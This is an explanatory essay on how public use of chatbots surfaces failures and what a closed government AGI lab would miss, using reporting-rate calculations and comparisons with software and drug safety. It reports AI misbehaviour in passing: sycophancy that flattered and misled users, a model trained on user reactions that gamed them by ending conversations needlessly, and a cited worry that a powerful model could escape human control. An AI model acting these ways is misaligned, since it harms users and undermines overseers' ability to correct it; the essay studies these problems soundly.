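# Losing mass-user feedback as a way of discovering AI failures in a closed government lab

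## Public release as a test, and the proposal to do without it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then write replies to what users type. A model's behaviour comes from this training rather than from instructions that engineers write line by line, so developers mostly have to try a request to find out how the model will answer it. A failure is behaviour that the developer did not intend and would want to correct. For instance, a hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact, and sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests. People can also provoke failures on purpose with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

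Companies find some failures before anyone outside sees the model. They find others through mass deployment, which means offering the model to the general public, with millions to hundreds of millions of users. Some users complain about the failures they run into, and the company corrects what it hears about, but some users are also harmed. Since 2024, people in the United States have seriously discussed having the government build the most capable AI itself, possibly in secret. A secret lab would have few users, so it would put fewer of them at risk but also receive fewer reports of failures.

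### How a company tests a chatbot before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company checks an update to ChatGPT. OpenAI runs the candidate model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talk to it at length and judge whether it behaves as it should (informally called "vibe checks"). Safety evaluations can block a launch. As of spring 2025, they focused on harm a malicious user might do with the model and on its answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a release. It then promised to change this.

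OpenAI also red-teams its most capable models and new products that carry unusual risk, which means that testers, some of them outsiders, deliberately try to make the system fail. The last check is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model while the rest keep the old one. The company then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use.

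These checks have different blind spots. A fixed test catches only what somebody thought to test for. Staff who chat with the model can notice things that no test covers, but they are a small group with similar jobs and they know the product very well. The A/B test exposes the model to ordinary people, but OpenAI sees their reactions as aggregate numbers, and a thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, not that it was good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that had scored well but made the model markedly sycophantic. It concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that it relies on real use to reveal problems with subtle matters such as tone. It's also hard to write tests for uses that people have only just taken up. OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less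 of a year earlier.

### Why OpenAI expects to learn from release

The company had made the general argument two years before. It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer ahead of its release, and OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) still held that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways in which people will use or abuse the technology. Users supplied raw material for repairs as well. OpenAI named answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect as a main source of data for improving accuracy, and put GPT-4 at 40% more likely to produce factual content than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. (It did not say how much of that gain came from the flagged answers and how much from GPT-4 being a better model to begin with.)

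The most concrete evidence is older and concerns misuse. In June 2020 OpenAI began letting developers and researchers build applications on its GPT-3 model through an interface it controlled. It expected misuse to come mainly from organised campaigns of political disinformation, and had designed its guidelines and detection for those. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it went on to stop hundreds of actors who were misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output, because past propaganda campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading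 content might be the greater danger. It also found that academic test sets often didn't match the risks it saw in practice, for example because they used multiple-choice questions where real users ask for free text.

This is a company's report on its own success, without published statistics, so it deserves some skepticism, but the pattern is believable. GPT-3 started as a private trial, and access stayed behind a waiting list for much of the period. Developers built applications that had their own users, so the population was larger than the list of developers but still far smaller than the general public. This matters for a closed lab because a fairly modest number of outsiders with their own purposes was enough to change OpenAI's idea of what misuse looks like.

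### The doctrine of iterative deployment, and the case of GPT-2

OpenAI has a policy it calls iterative deployment, under which it releases models in steps and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an OpenAI post from March 2025, explains the reasoning, which depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI writes that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across all cognitive work) to arrive in a jump. In that case, a lab can learn little about AGI from today's systems and can prepare only by handling them with more caution than their power warrants. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so each is a reasonable guide to the next and, in the company's words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The post adds that releasing models gives society time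 to adapt and lets people benefit from them.

OpenAI offers GPT-2 as its example of the older way of thinking. In February 2019 it announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing as concerns. In May OpenAI moved to what it called staged release, publishing a medium-sized model and giving the larger ones to selected partners in AI and security. In August it released a third size and said that malicious use of that model, or a finding by one of the partners, could still change the plan for the full model. It released the full model in November. By then, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several outside researchers had reproduced the work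 in whole or in part.

With the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Much of what it had learned in those nine months came from invited partners. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. Neither study required a public release of the full model, and a closed lab could commission similar ones.

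Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 announcement who later headed OpenAI's policy research, objected to the company's retelling. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him calling the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one. He also denied that anybody's caution had rested on a belief in sudden AGI. The 2019 text mostly supports him, since it discusses spam and fake news and doesn't mention a leap to AGI. But it also treats the decision as a kind of rehearsal for harder publication decisions, which gives some support to OpenAI's talk of practising. Brundage's larger worry was that if the company treats GPT-2 as an example of excessive caution, the next person who wants to hold a model back will need overwhelming evidence of imminent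 danger.

Iterative deployment depends on each model resembling the one before it. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the approach works best when a developer releases models very often with small changes, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would stay that close to one another. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts the policy for current models but thinks it sound only if a lab also uses it to work out when to stop. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, went further, describing the approach to Nolan as "reckless experimenting on the public".

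OpenAI acknowledges in its statement that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it foresees models whose risks outweigh their benefits. It might test those models in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or keep them to itself and release only the tools they develop. A company that did this would be running something close to a closed lab, and would also have to find failures without public use.

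For now the public is very large. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users that summer, as CTV News reported. At its developer conference at the end of September, the company said more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to the Serbian news item *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026). If a closed lab had, for illustration, ten thousand users, ChatGPT's weekly public would be 120,000 times as large.

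### A government lab without a public

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The comparison suggests that access to the result would be restricted. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) compares the wartime bomb project with the Apollo moon programme. The government paid for both, and each took about 0.4% of US national output a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was classified, led by the military and devoted to a single weapon, whereas Apollo was civilian and public and spread its technology widely. Chessen and Martell want an AI programme modelled on Apollo, partly because they expect people to distrust anything built in secret.

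Government ownership does not by itself mean few users. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought expects that a single project would give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI, because competition pushes companies to sell better products to more people sooner. But it notes that the government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. Such a project might have as many users as ChatGPT has now. This access would rest on policy, however, which is easier to reverse than the need to keep up with a competitor. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, chiefly because it concentrates power. Another of its reasons is that, with no rival projects, fewer people outside would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose what the project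 got wrong.

Secrecy cuts the number of users. A closed government lab is a state-run developer of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) that lets only its own staff and selected officials use its models. It relies on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, before or without public release. This spares the public a lot of harm, but it has its own dangers. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that a spy could steal an internally deployed model, that its developers could misuse it, and that a sufficiently powerful model might escape human control before its training is finished.

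Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but asks how to make one safer. She proposes that technical teams report to the project's leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of capabilities specified in advance. Staff who disagreed would have a protected channel for dissent. For emergencies she suggests a copy of CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence that in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These measures could make a closed lab quicker than a company at passing a warning upwards. But someone must first notice the problem, and in her scheme that falls to the technical teams who work directly with the model. She also doubts that anyone could learn by trial and error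 in the most serious case, losing control of an AI more powerful than its makers, because the loss would be irreversible, and for the same reason public release is no use as a test for that kind of failure.

How much a closed lab would miss depends on which version a government builds. In the strictest, a cleared-staff lab, the only users are the people with security clearances who work there. A government-service lab also offers its models to government employees, who use them for ordinary office work and don't help build them. Either could exist beside commercial companies that still serve the public with their own models, and the lab could then study the failures their users encounter for clues about its own model. But those companies might not be able to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the executive direct industry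 for national defence, to take so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute how far the Act extends. The companies might then be left serving the public with older systems, whose failures would be less informative about the lab's model.

Two quantities make the comparison more exact. The occurrence rate, p, is the chance that one use of the model produces a given failure. The reporting rate, r, is the chance that someone notices a failure that occurs and that it reaches someone who can fix it. A closed lab has far fewer uses of the model, so a failure with a small p has fewer chances to appear. Its r might well be higher than a company's, since its users are trained and the developers may work nearby. Its users also ask for different things than the public does, which changes p. For some failures, p may be close to zero until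 someone uses the model in a new way. These differences raise the questions of which failures such a lab would miss and whether it could find them another way.

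## How much use it takes to reveal a rare failure

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice once in every million uses. A calculation with p and r shows how likely its developer is to hear of the failure, and how far a closed lab can make up for having fewer users by examining each use more closely.

### The chance of at least one report

A use of the model leads to a report only if the failure occurs (probability p) and word of it then gets through (probability r). Both happen with probability pr, so a single use leads to no report with probability 1 − pr. If uses don't affect one another, n of them all pass without a report with probability (1 − pr)^n. The chance that the lab hears of the failure at least once is therefore

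1 − (1 − pr)^n

and the average number of reports is npr.

When p is small, the chance of at least one report depends almost entirely on the product npr. The chance is just under 10% when npr is 0.1, 63% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. Doubling r, the share of failures the lab hears about, therefore raises the chance as much as doubling n, the use of its model. A closed lab can't easily raise n, so its opportunity is to raise r.

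In reality, uses affect one another. Once someone posts a jailbreak online, thousands of people may try it the same evening. This bunches reports together without changing their average number, so a lab may wait longer for a first report than the formula predicts.

### A public product and a closed lab compared

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A public product has a billion uses a week, and one failure in a hundred reaches someone who can fix it (r = 0.01). A closed lab has a million uses a week, or a hundred for each of ten thousand staff. The lab reviews nearly all of these uses and catches nine failures in ten (r = 0.9). For now, the example assumes that p is the same in both places.

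| | Public product | Closed lab |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per week | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Reporting rate, r | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| **Failure with p = 1 in a million** | | |
| Failures per week | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected reports per week | 10 | 0.9 |
| Chance of at least one report in a week | over 99.9% | 59% |
| **Failure with p = 1 in 100 million** | | |
| Expected reports per week | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Mean wait for the first report | 10 weeks | about 111 weeks |

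The public product has a thousand times as much use but only about eleven times as many reports. This hardly matters for the more common failure, because the closed lab waits a little over a week on average for its first report. For the rarer failure, the average wait is ten weeks for the company and more than two years for the lab, which would probably have replaced the model by then. To have a 95% chance of at least one report of the rarer failure, the lab would have to wait more than six years, compared with about 30 weeks for the company.

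A single odd answer can look like a fluke, so a lab might take a problem seriously only after the third report. That widens the gap. For the more common failure, the company has a 99.7% chance of getting at least three reports in a given week, while the lab has about a 6% chance.

Both values of r are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If one public failure in ten reached the company instead of one in a hundred, the company would receive 111 times as many reports as the closed lab. If fewer than one in a thousand did, the lab would hear of more failures than the company. Achieving an r of 0.9 would also take a lot of labor. At one minute per conversation, reading a million conversations a week would occupy more than 400 people full-time. A lab would probably use software for the first pass, and every failure the software missed would lower r.

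However much the lab spends, r, the share of failures it catches, cannot exceed 1. A lab that already catches nine failures in ten would catch only 11% more with perfect inspection. If a company hears of one failure in a hundred, a lab that catches every failure gets 100 times as many reports for the same amount of use. With a thousandth of the company's use, even that lab would get only a tenth as many reports. A smaller lab with ten thousand uses a week would get only a thousandth as many, even if it missed nothing.

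### What a lab can conclude from silence

A lab that has heard of no failures still needs to know how common they could be. Surgeons face the same question when they report a series of operations without a death. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients suffered an event, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n.

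This "rule of three" follows from the same reasoning as before. If an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The largest p still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n once n is above 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Even with 20 cases, the rule gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

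Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were still consistent with rates of such injuries as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100. He adds that a small series gives a higher limit because surgeons know less about the danger, not because the operation is more dangerous there.

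The rule needs an adjustment for an AI lab, because the lab doesn't hear of every failure. A period without reports limits pr instead of p, so the limit on p is 3/(nr). After a year without a report, the closed lab in the example could be 95% confident that p was below about 6.4 in 100 million. That is very safe for ten thousand staff, since it means at most about three such failures a year. But at a billion uses a week, the same rate would produce 64 failures a week. So if a government later offered the lab's model to the public, a year without reports inside the lab would be weak evidence about the first week of public use.

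The adjusted rule also requires the lab to know r. If reviewers don't recognise a kind of failure, r is zero for that kind, and a lack of reports puts no upper limit on p. This is a real possibility with failures like sycophancy, where the person who receives the bad answer tends to be pleased with it.

### When p is zero for the lab's own staff

So far we have assumed that p is the same for both groups of users, which favours the closed lab. A model's failure rate depends partly on who is using it. Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026) describes the same dependence in ordinary software, where users choose which functions to run and supply the input that triggers coding mistakes.

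The overall p is an average across all kinds of use, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose, again for illustration, that one public conversation in a thousand is with someone who is developing a delusion, and that the model encourages the delusion in one in a thousand of those conversations. The overall p is then one in a million, and the company can expect ten reports a week. If nobody on the closed lab's staff ever talks to the model while developing a delusion, p is zero there. npr is then also zero, however large n and r are, and the lab will never see a case. The rule of three would still hold, but only for the lab's own mix of users.

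Two failures with the same p in public use can therefore be very different problems for a closed lab. More use and better inspection will eventually reveal a failure that affects all kinds of users equally. If a failure is confined to one kind of user, the lab needs users of that kind, though it may not need many, and somebody has to think of looking there first. In the example, about 3,300 conversations with people who were developing delusions would give the lab a 95% chance of catching the failure at r = 0.9, whereas the company went through a billion conversations a week to get its ten reports.

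Brady, Anderson and Ball reach a similar conclusion in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, which mathematically models a program with many bugs that testers find and remove one by one. They show that testing removes the fewest bugs consistent with passing the tests, and that bugs outside the testers' area of focus remain. A change in how people use the program can later trigger these bugs. The tests also give "virtually no further information" about how the program will perform for customers whose inputs differ from the testers'.

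Brady and colleagues say this matches their own experience of developing software. A debugging team improves a program quickly at first, then finds fewer and fewer bugs, but a different tester often finds important ones quite soon. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, when outside developers' applications attracted kinds of misuse that the company hadn't planned for. It suggests that a closed lab whose staff have stopped finding failures should be slow to conclude that few are left, and that a hundred new users with different habits might be more useful to it than another year with the same users.

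### Whether other technologies became safer through use

Nobody has directly compared the failures found in a closed lab with those found through a public product, so people who argue about this tend to compare AI with other technologies. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, his podcast interview with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, Dwarkesh Patel said he couldn't think of another field of engineering that had made its product safer "mostly through just thinking about how to make it safe". He said that aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and that bugs in Linux are now much harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason why superhuman AI should be different, especially since nobody knows yet how people will interact with it.

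Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build a superhuman AI directly, without selling weaker products along the way. His reason was that the market pushes companies into a "rat race" with difficult trade-offs, and a lab that stays out of it can concentrate on research. But over the past year he had become more favourable to releasing AI in steps, and he told Patel that this might change the company's plans.

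Sutskever's main argument for gradual release was different from Patel's. He thinks that people, including most of those who build powerful AI, can't imagine it from a description and will only take it seriously once they see it. He expects that governments and the public will then want to act, and that AI companies will become much more careful. He also said that he would release even a superintelligence gradually, and that it would go through a period of trial and error as it learned new jobs. That is closer to Patel's point about developers finding and correcting faults, but Sutskever meant that the AI itself would learn.

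If the main purpose of release is to show people what AI can do, a closed government lab could achieve some of that with demonstrations to legislators and the press. But demonstrations are nearly useless for finding faults, because they cover very few inputs and the lab chooses them.

Patel gave no figures, and much of his claim depends on the word "mostly". Aircraft and Linux also differ from chatbots in ways that affect r. Fatal crashes are hard to overlook, so r is close to 1 for them, and investigators can often work out which part failed. Anyone who finds a bug in Linux can read the code and propose a fix. A chatbot's false statement may leave no trace except a user's false belief, and even if the developer hears about it, there is usually no single line of code to change. So use will probably improve a chatbot less per failure than it improved aircraft or Linux.

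Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* also offers at least a partial counterexample to Patel's claim. It describes a method, used by IBM and other organisations, in which programmers never run their own code. They write a precise specification of what the program must do in every circumstance, then check together that each part of the program meets it. Every member of the team has to agree that it does before a separate team runs the program for the first time.

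Across more than half a million lines of code, Linger reports an average of 3.3 errors per thousand lines in all testing from the first run onwards, compared with 30 to 50 per thousand typically present in traditionally written software when testing begins. On these figures, careful thought removed around nine errors in ten before anyone ran the program. One project, a 33,000-line part of a helicopter's avionics, needed 79 corrections. The figures come from the IBM centre that promoted the method, and the projects may have had unusually good programmers, so the true advantage could well be smaller. Even if it were considerably smaller, careful thought would still have made a substantial contribution.

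A closed AI lab can't simply copy this method, which works because programmers can state exactly what a correct program does and then compare the code with that statement. Nobody can specify a good answer to a grieving widow that exactly, and a language model has no readable code to check against a specification. The second team's job is easier to copy. That team estimates how often users will do each thing, partly from their use of earlier versions, and draws its tests at random in those proportions. According to Linger, this is more than 20 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as the usual practice of testing each path through the code. So even the method that comes closest to making software safe by reasoning alone depends on knowing what users do.

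### Rare faults in IBM's software

The best evidence on how long use exposes software faults comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of the history of faults in IBM's mainframe programs. His data are unusual because they record how much customers used the software. Jones (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that IBM charged customers by machine use and so had to measure it. In most other data the faults "just magically appear", with no record of how many uses it took to find them. Without that number, nobody can tell a rare fault in a heavily used program from a common fault in a little-used one.

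Adams found that faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. According to Linger, failure rates in large systems span about four orders of magnitude, so some user runs into the most common faults every few hours, while the rarest may take decades of use to appear. Fewer than 3% of the faults cause nearly two-thirds of the failures that users report. This is encouraging for a closed lab, because a small amount of use reveals those faults. If failures in AI models have a similar spread, a lab with a million uses a week would find most of the problems that would trouble its users within the first few weeks.

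After that, progress slows. Take three faults that cause failures once in 100 uses, once in 10,000 and once in a million, and assume that testers notice every failure. After 1,000 uses, they've almost certainly found the first, but they have only about a 10% chance of having found the second and a 0.1% chance for the third. The remaining faults are mostly too rare to have shown up yet. Each fault's chance of surviving falls exponentially with testing, but Brady and colleagues show that in a large system the overall failure rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tests, and that this is what Adams measured. To make such a system ten times as reliable, developers have to test it about ten times as much. For it to run 10,000 hours between failures, they have to test it for at least 10,000 hours.

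The rule applies to the worked example if we count only the uses whose failures someone would catch, which is n times r. The company then has about 10 million effective tests a week and the lab 900,000. If both started with the same model and repaired every failure they heard about, the lab's model would be about eleven times as likely to fail on any given use. But the lab would also have a thousandth of the uses, so it would have only about a ninetieth as many failures in total. A closed lab can therefore have a less reliable model but a better safety record. The higher failure rate is a small concern while the model does office work for ten thousand people, but a much larger one if officials start to rely on it for a few very important decisions, where one failure could do a lot of damage.

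Repairs work differently in AI models than in IBM's programs. The 1/t rule assumes that developers trace each failure to a bug and remove it. Even in ordinary software this goes wrong fairly often, and Linger writes that the worst faults usually came from attempts to fix others. Developers mostly repair a language model by training it further, which can change its behaviour on subjects unrelated to the complaint. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 shows that a new version can introduce a failure. Each such change makes some of the earlier testing obsolete, so the lab needs new use to regain part of its confidence. This is worse for a lab that accumulates uses slowly. In the worked example, the company does as much effective testing in about five weeks as the closed lab does in a year.

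### Harms that drug trials miss

Medicine is a closer comparison, because drug companies must test a product on a small, closely watched group before selling it to the public. The Hospitalist reported that most of the main trials behind approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If nobody in a trial of 1,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the rule of three still allows for a rate of up to 3 in 1,000. If a million people later take the drug, that could mean 3,000 cases.

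*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) tracked the 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, over a median of 11.7 years. For 32% of them, a new safety problem led to official action after approval. The 123 actions included 3 withdrawals from the market, 61 new boxed warnings (prominent warnings on a drug's label) and 59 FDA safety communications (Brennan, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, 2017).

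This partly supports Patel, because wide use exposed problems with nearly a third of the drugs that had passed small trials. But it also shows how much the trials had got right. Only three of the problems were serious enough for a withdrawal, and the FDA dealt with the rest by warning doctors and patients. The other two-thirds of the drugs went more than a decade without official action, although some may have harmful effects that nobody has traced to them.

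Less testing before release seems to leave more problems for the public to find. Downing and colleagues found higher rates of safety problems among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on earlier evidence, and among drugs that it approved close to its deadline. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, or 69%, later needed some safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier study's 32%, because most of the cancer drugs needed only new text in the ordinary warnings section of the label, which the earlier study didn't count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, had a withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication, though there was less time for problems to emerge than in the earlier study.

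Rare AI failures are harder to find than rare drug side effects in some ways and easier in others. A drug stays the same after approval, so evidence about it accumulates for years, while AI companies replace their models often. People who write jailbreaks also search for ways to make a model harmful, and nothing similar happens when a patient takes a drug. But AI failures are often easier to identify. Drug researchers often can't tell whether a given heart attack came from the drug, so they need a comparison group, while a reviewer can often see from a single transcript that a chatbot gave dangerous advice. A lab can also easily run its model millions of times without putting a patient at risk, for instance by replaying recorded conversations, but it's much harder to produce inputs that resemble what a varied public would type.

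## How a failure in use comes to the lab's attention

The worked example assumed that one public failure in a hundred reaches someone who can fix it. That can happen because the user presses a feedback button, complains online or talks to a journalist, or because software finds the conversation in the company's logs. Each channel misses different kinds of failure, and a closed lab could copy some channels much more easily than others.

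### Ratings, and what users type next

Most chatbots let users mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The chatbot's developer receives the rating along with the reply, and sometimes a reason picked from a menu. This feedback would be very useful, but people rarely give it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google had built for its own developers. The 372 regular users they sampled had about 36,000 turns of conversation with the assistant over nine weeks and rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%.

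Google's tool, like a closed lab's, was used only by people inside the organization that made it. It had more than 10,000 users, but they rarely rated its answers. So a closed lab shouldn't expect a high r just because its users are insiders. It would have to make reporting part of their job or read the conversations itself.

The rate for ChatGPT seems to be even lower. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one in every 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025. The sample contained roughly 60,000 replies that a user had rated and then followed with another message, which implies about 600 million across all conversations that year. Daily messages grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion. If growth was steady, people sent about 450 billion messages and rated a little over one reply in a thousand. The true rate is somewhat higher, because this count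 omits ratings that came at the end of a conversation. Since 86% of the ratings were thumbs-up, only about two replies in 10,000 got a thumbs-down. That is still around 1.6 million a week, far too many for staff to read, so most can reach an engineer only as part of a percentage or as training data.

A low rate of ratings doesn't prove that r is low, because people might rate only bad answers. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) allows a rough check. Members of the public gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of a research chatbot's replies. Paid reviewers judged 17.5% of a sample of unrated replies to be less than good. Even if every thumbs-down was deserved, users had flagged at most about one bad reply in nine. Most of their complaints were about nonsensical or off-topic replies, which anyone can spot. Users probably flag a much smaller share of false statements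 that sound plausible.

The ratings people do give are noisy. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a report on an earlier public chatbot, paid reviewers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes.

Users reveal more in what they type next than in ratings, such as when they correct the model or repeat a request. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports such feedback in 454 of 1,000 conversations from one public collection and 485 of 1,000 from another, counting only conversations with more than one exchange. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each message from Google's developers. It labeled about 8% of turns positive or negative, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. Nearly all of these labels were negative. The model's label matched a human's in 75% of the cases the researchers checked.

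Chatterji and colleagues had much less success with a similar method. Their human labellers barely agreed about whether a user was satisfied, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nam's two labellers scored 0.72. One likely reason is that Nam's labellers could read the chatbot's replies, while Chatterji's, at OpenAI, saw only the user's side. Nam also checked equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative messages, which makes agreement easier. A closed lab that let reviewers see whole conversations would probably do better than OpenAI did. But the method measures how the user felt about an answer, and as Nam and colleagues acknowledge, a user can be annoyed by a correct answer or happy with one that is subtly wrong.

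### Comparison tests between versions

An A/B test between a new model and the old one lets the lab base a decision on these faint signals, because the groups of users it compares are large enough to reveal small differences in the average.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows how well this can work and how it can mislead. The developers of a chatbot trained two new versions to earn more "Love" reactions from users, one moderately and one aggressively, then tested both against the original, with at least a million prompts for each. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one, with the largest increases in emotional uses such as companionship and relationship support. Anyone judging by the reaction rate alone would have chosen the aggressive version, but it had also started ending conversations unnecessarily, presumably because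 people often respond warmly to a goodbye.

An average also hides rare failures. Suppose a new version gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies, and one in a hundred of the people who get such an answer presses thumbs-down. A test with a million replies would then include a hundred dangerous answers, but they would add only one thumbs-down. At ChatGPT's rate, the test would get around 200 anyway, and chance alone typically moves that total by about 14 in either direction, so nobody would notice the extra one.

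A closed lab could run tests of this size. In the worked example, its staff use the model a million times a week, so a three-way test like the one above would take about three weeks. The lab would learn which version its staff prefer, which is useful for office work but little help with failures they don't notice.

### Complaints, journalists and outside researchers

A complaint on social media contains far more information than a rating. People often post the exchange itself and explain what they think is wrong with it, and others can try the same prompt to see whether the failure recurs. But the people who complain are not typical users. The Decoder describes the users of OpenAI's Reddit forum as mostly highly engaged and technically skilled, while most people who use ChatGPT never explore its settings or choice of models.

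People misled by a chatbot may not complain. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. The senders thought they were sharing good news, so someone at OpenAI had to recognise that the emails pointed to a problem. Altman forwarded them and asked colleagues to look into them.

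Emails like these can't show how common a problem is. OpenAI could have found that out from its logs, but its investigators were searching them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and didn't yet know to look for signs of psychological distress.

Journalists can follow a failure beyond the conversation, into a hospital or a family. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. A conversation log may stop when a person becomes too ill to type, and it doesn't record what relatives saw. Press reports also prompt other institutions to respond, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy did to an earlier Times article by Hill. But press reporting is slow, and it depends on people who are free to talk. Staff at a secret lab could face prosecution for showing a reporter their conversations with its model, so the lab would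 lose nearly all such reporting.

Outside researchers can look for a problem before anyone complains. In autumn 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users about their emotional well-being and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. A flirtatious new voice mode had prompted the study, but voice turned out to make no difference. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes, on average, were those who used ChatGPT the most. (Heavy use might be a result of distress as well as a cause.)

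The researchers suggested that ChatGPT should nudge people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea was neglected for months. Someone had noticed the problem and told the company before the delay began. A closed lab could commission the same study, because the main part required about a thousand recruits, not a public launch. The lab could also ignore the results in the same way, and a newspaper would be less likely to find out.

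### Searching the logs for patterns

Every conversation with a commercial chatbot passes through its maker's computers, so the company could in principle inspect them all. But there are too many for people to read, and users don't want strangers reading what they have written about their health or marriage. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used AI to get around both problems.

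Clio has a language model write a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. A second program groups descriptions with similar meanings. Another model gives each group a title and summary, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse on a map. For privacy, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts see thousands of topics and their sizes but no individual conversations.

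Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the closed lab in the worked example could process its million weekly conversations for less than $500, whereas reading them manually would take more than 400 people.

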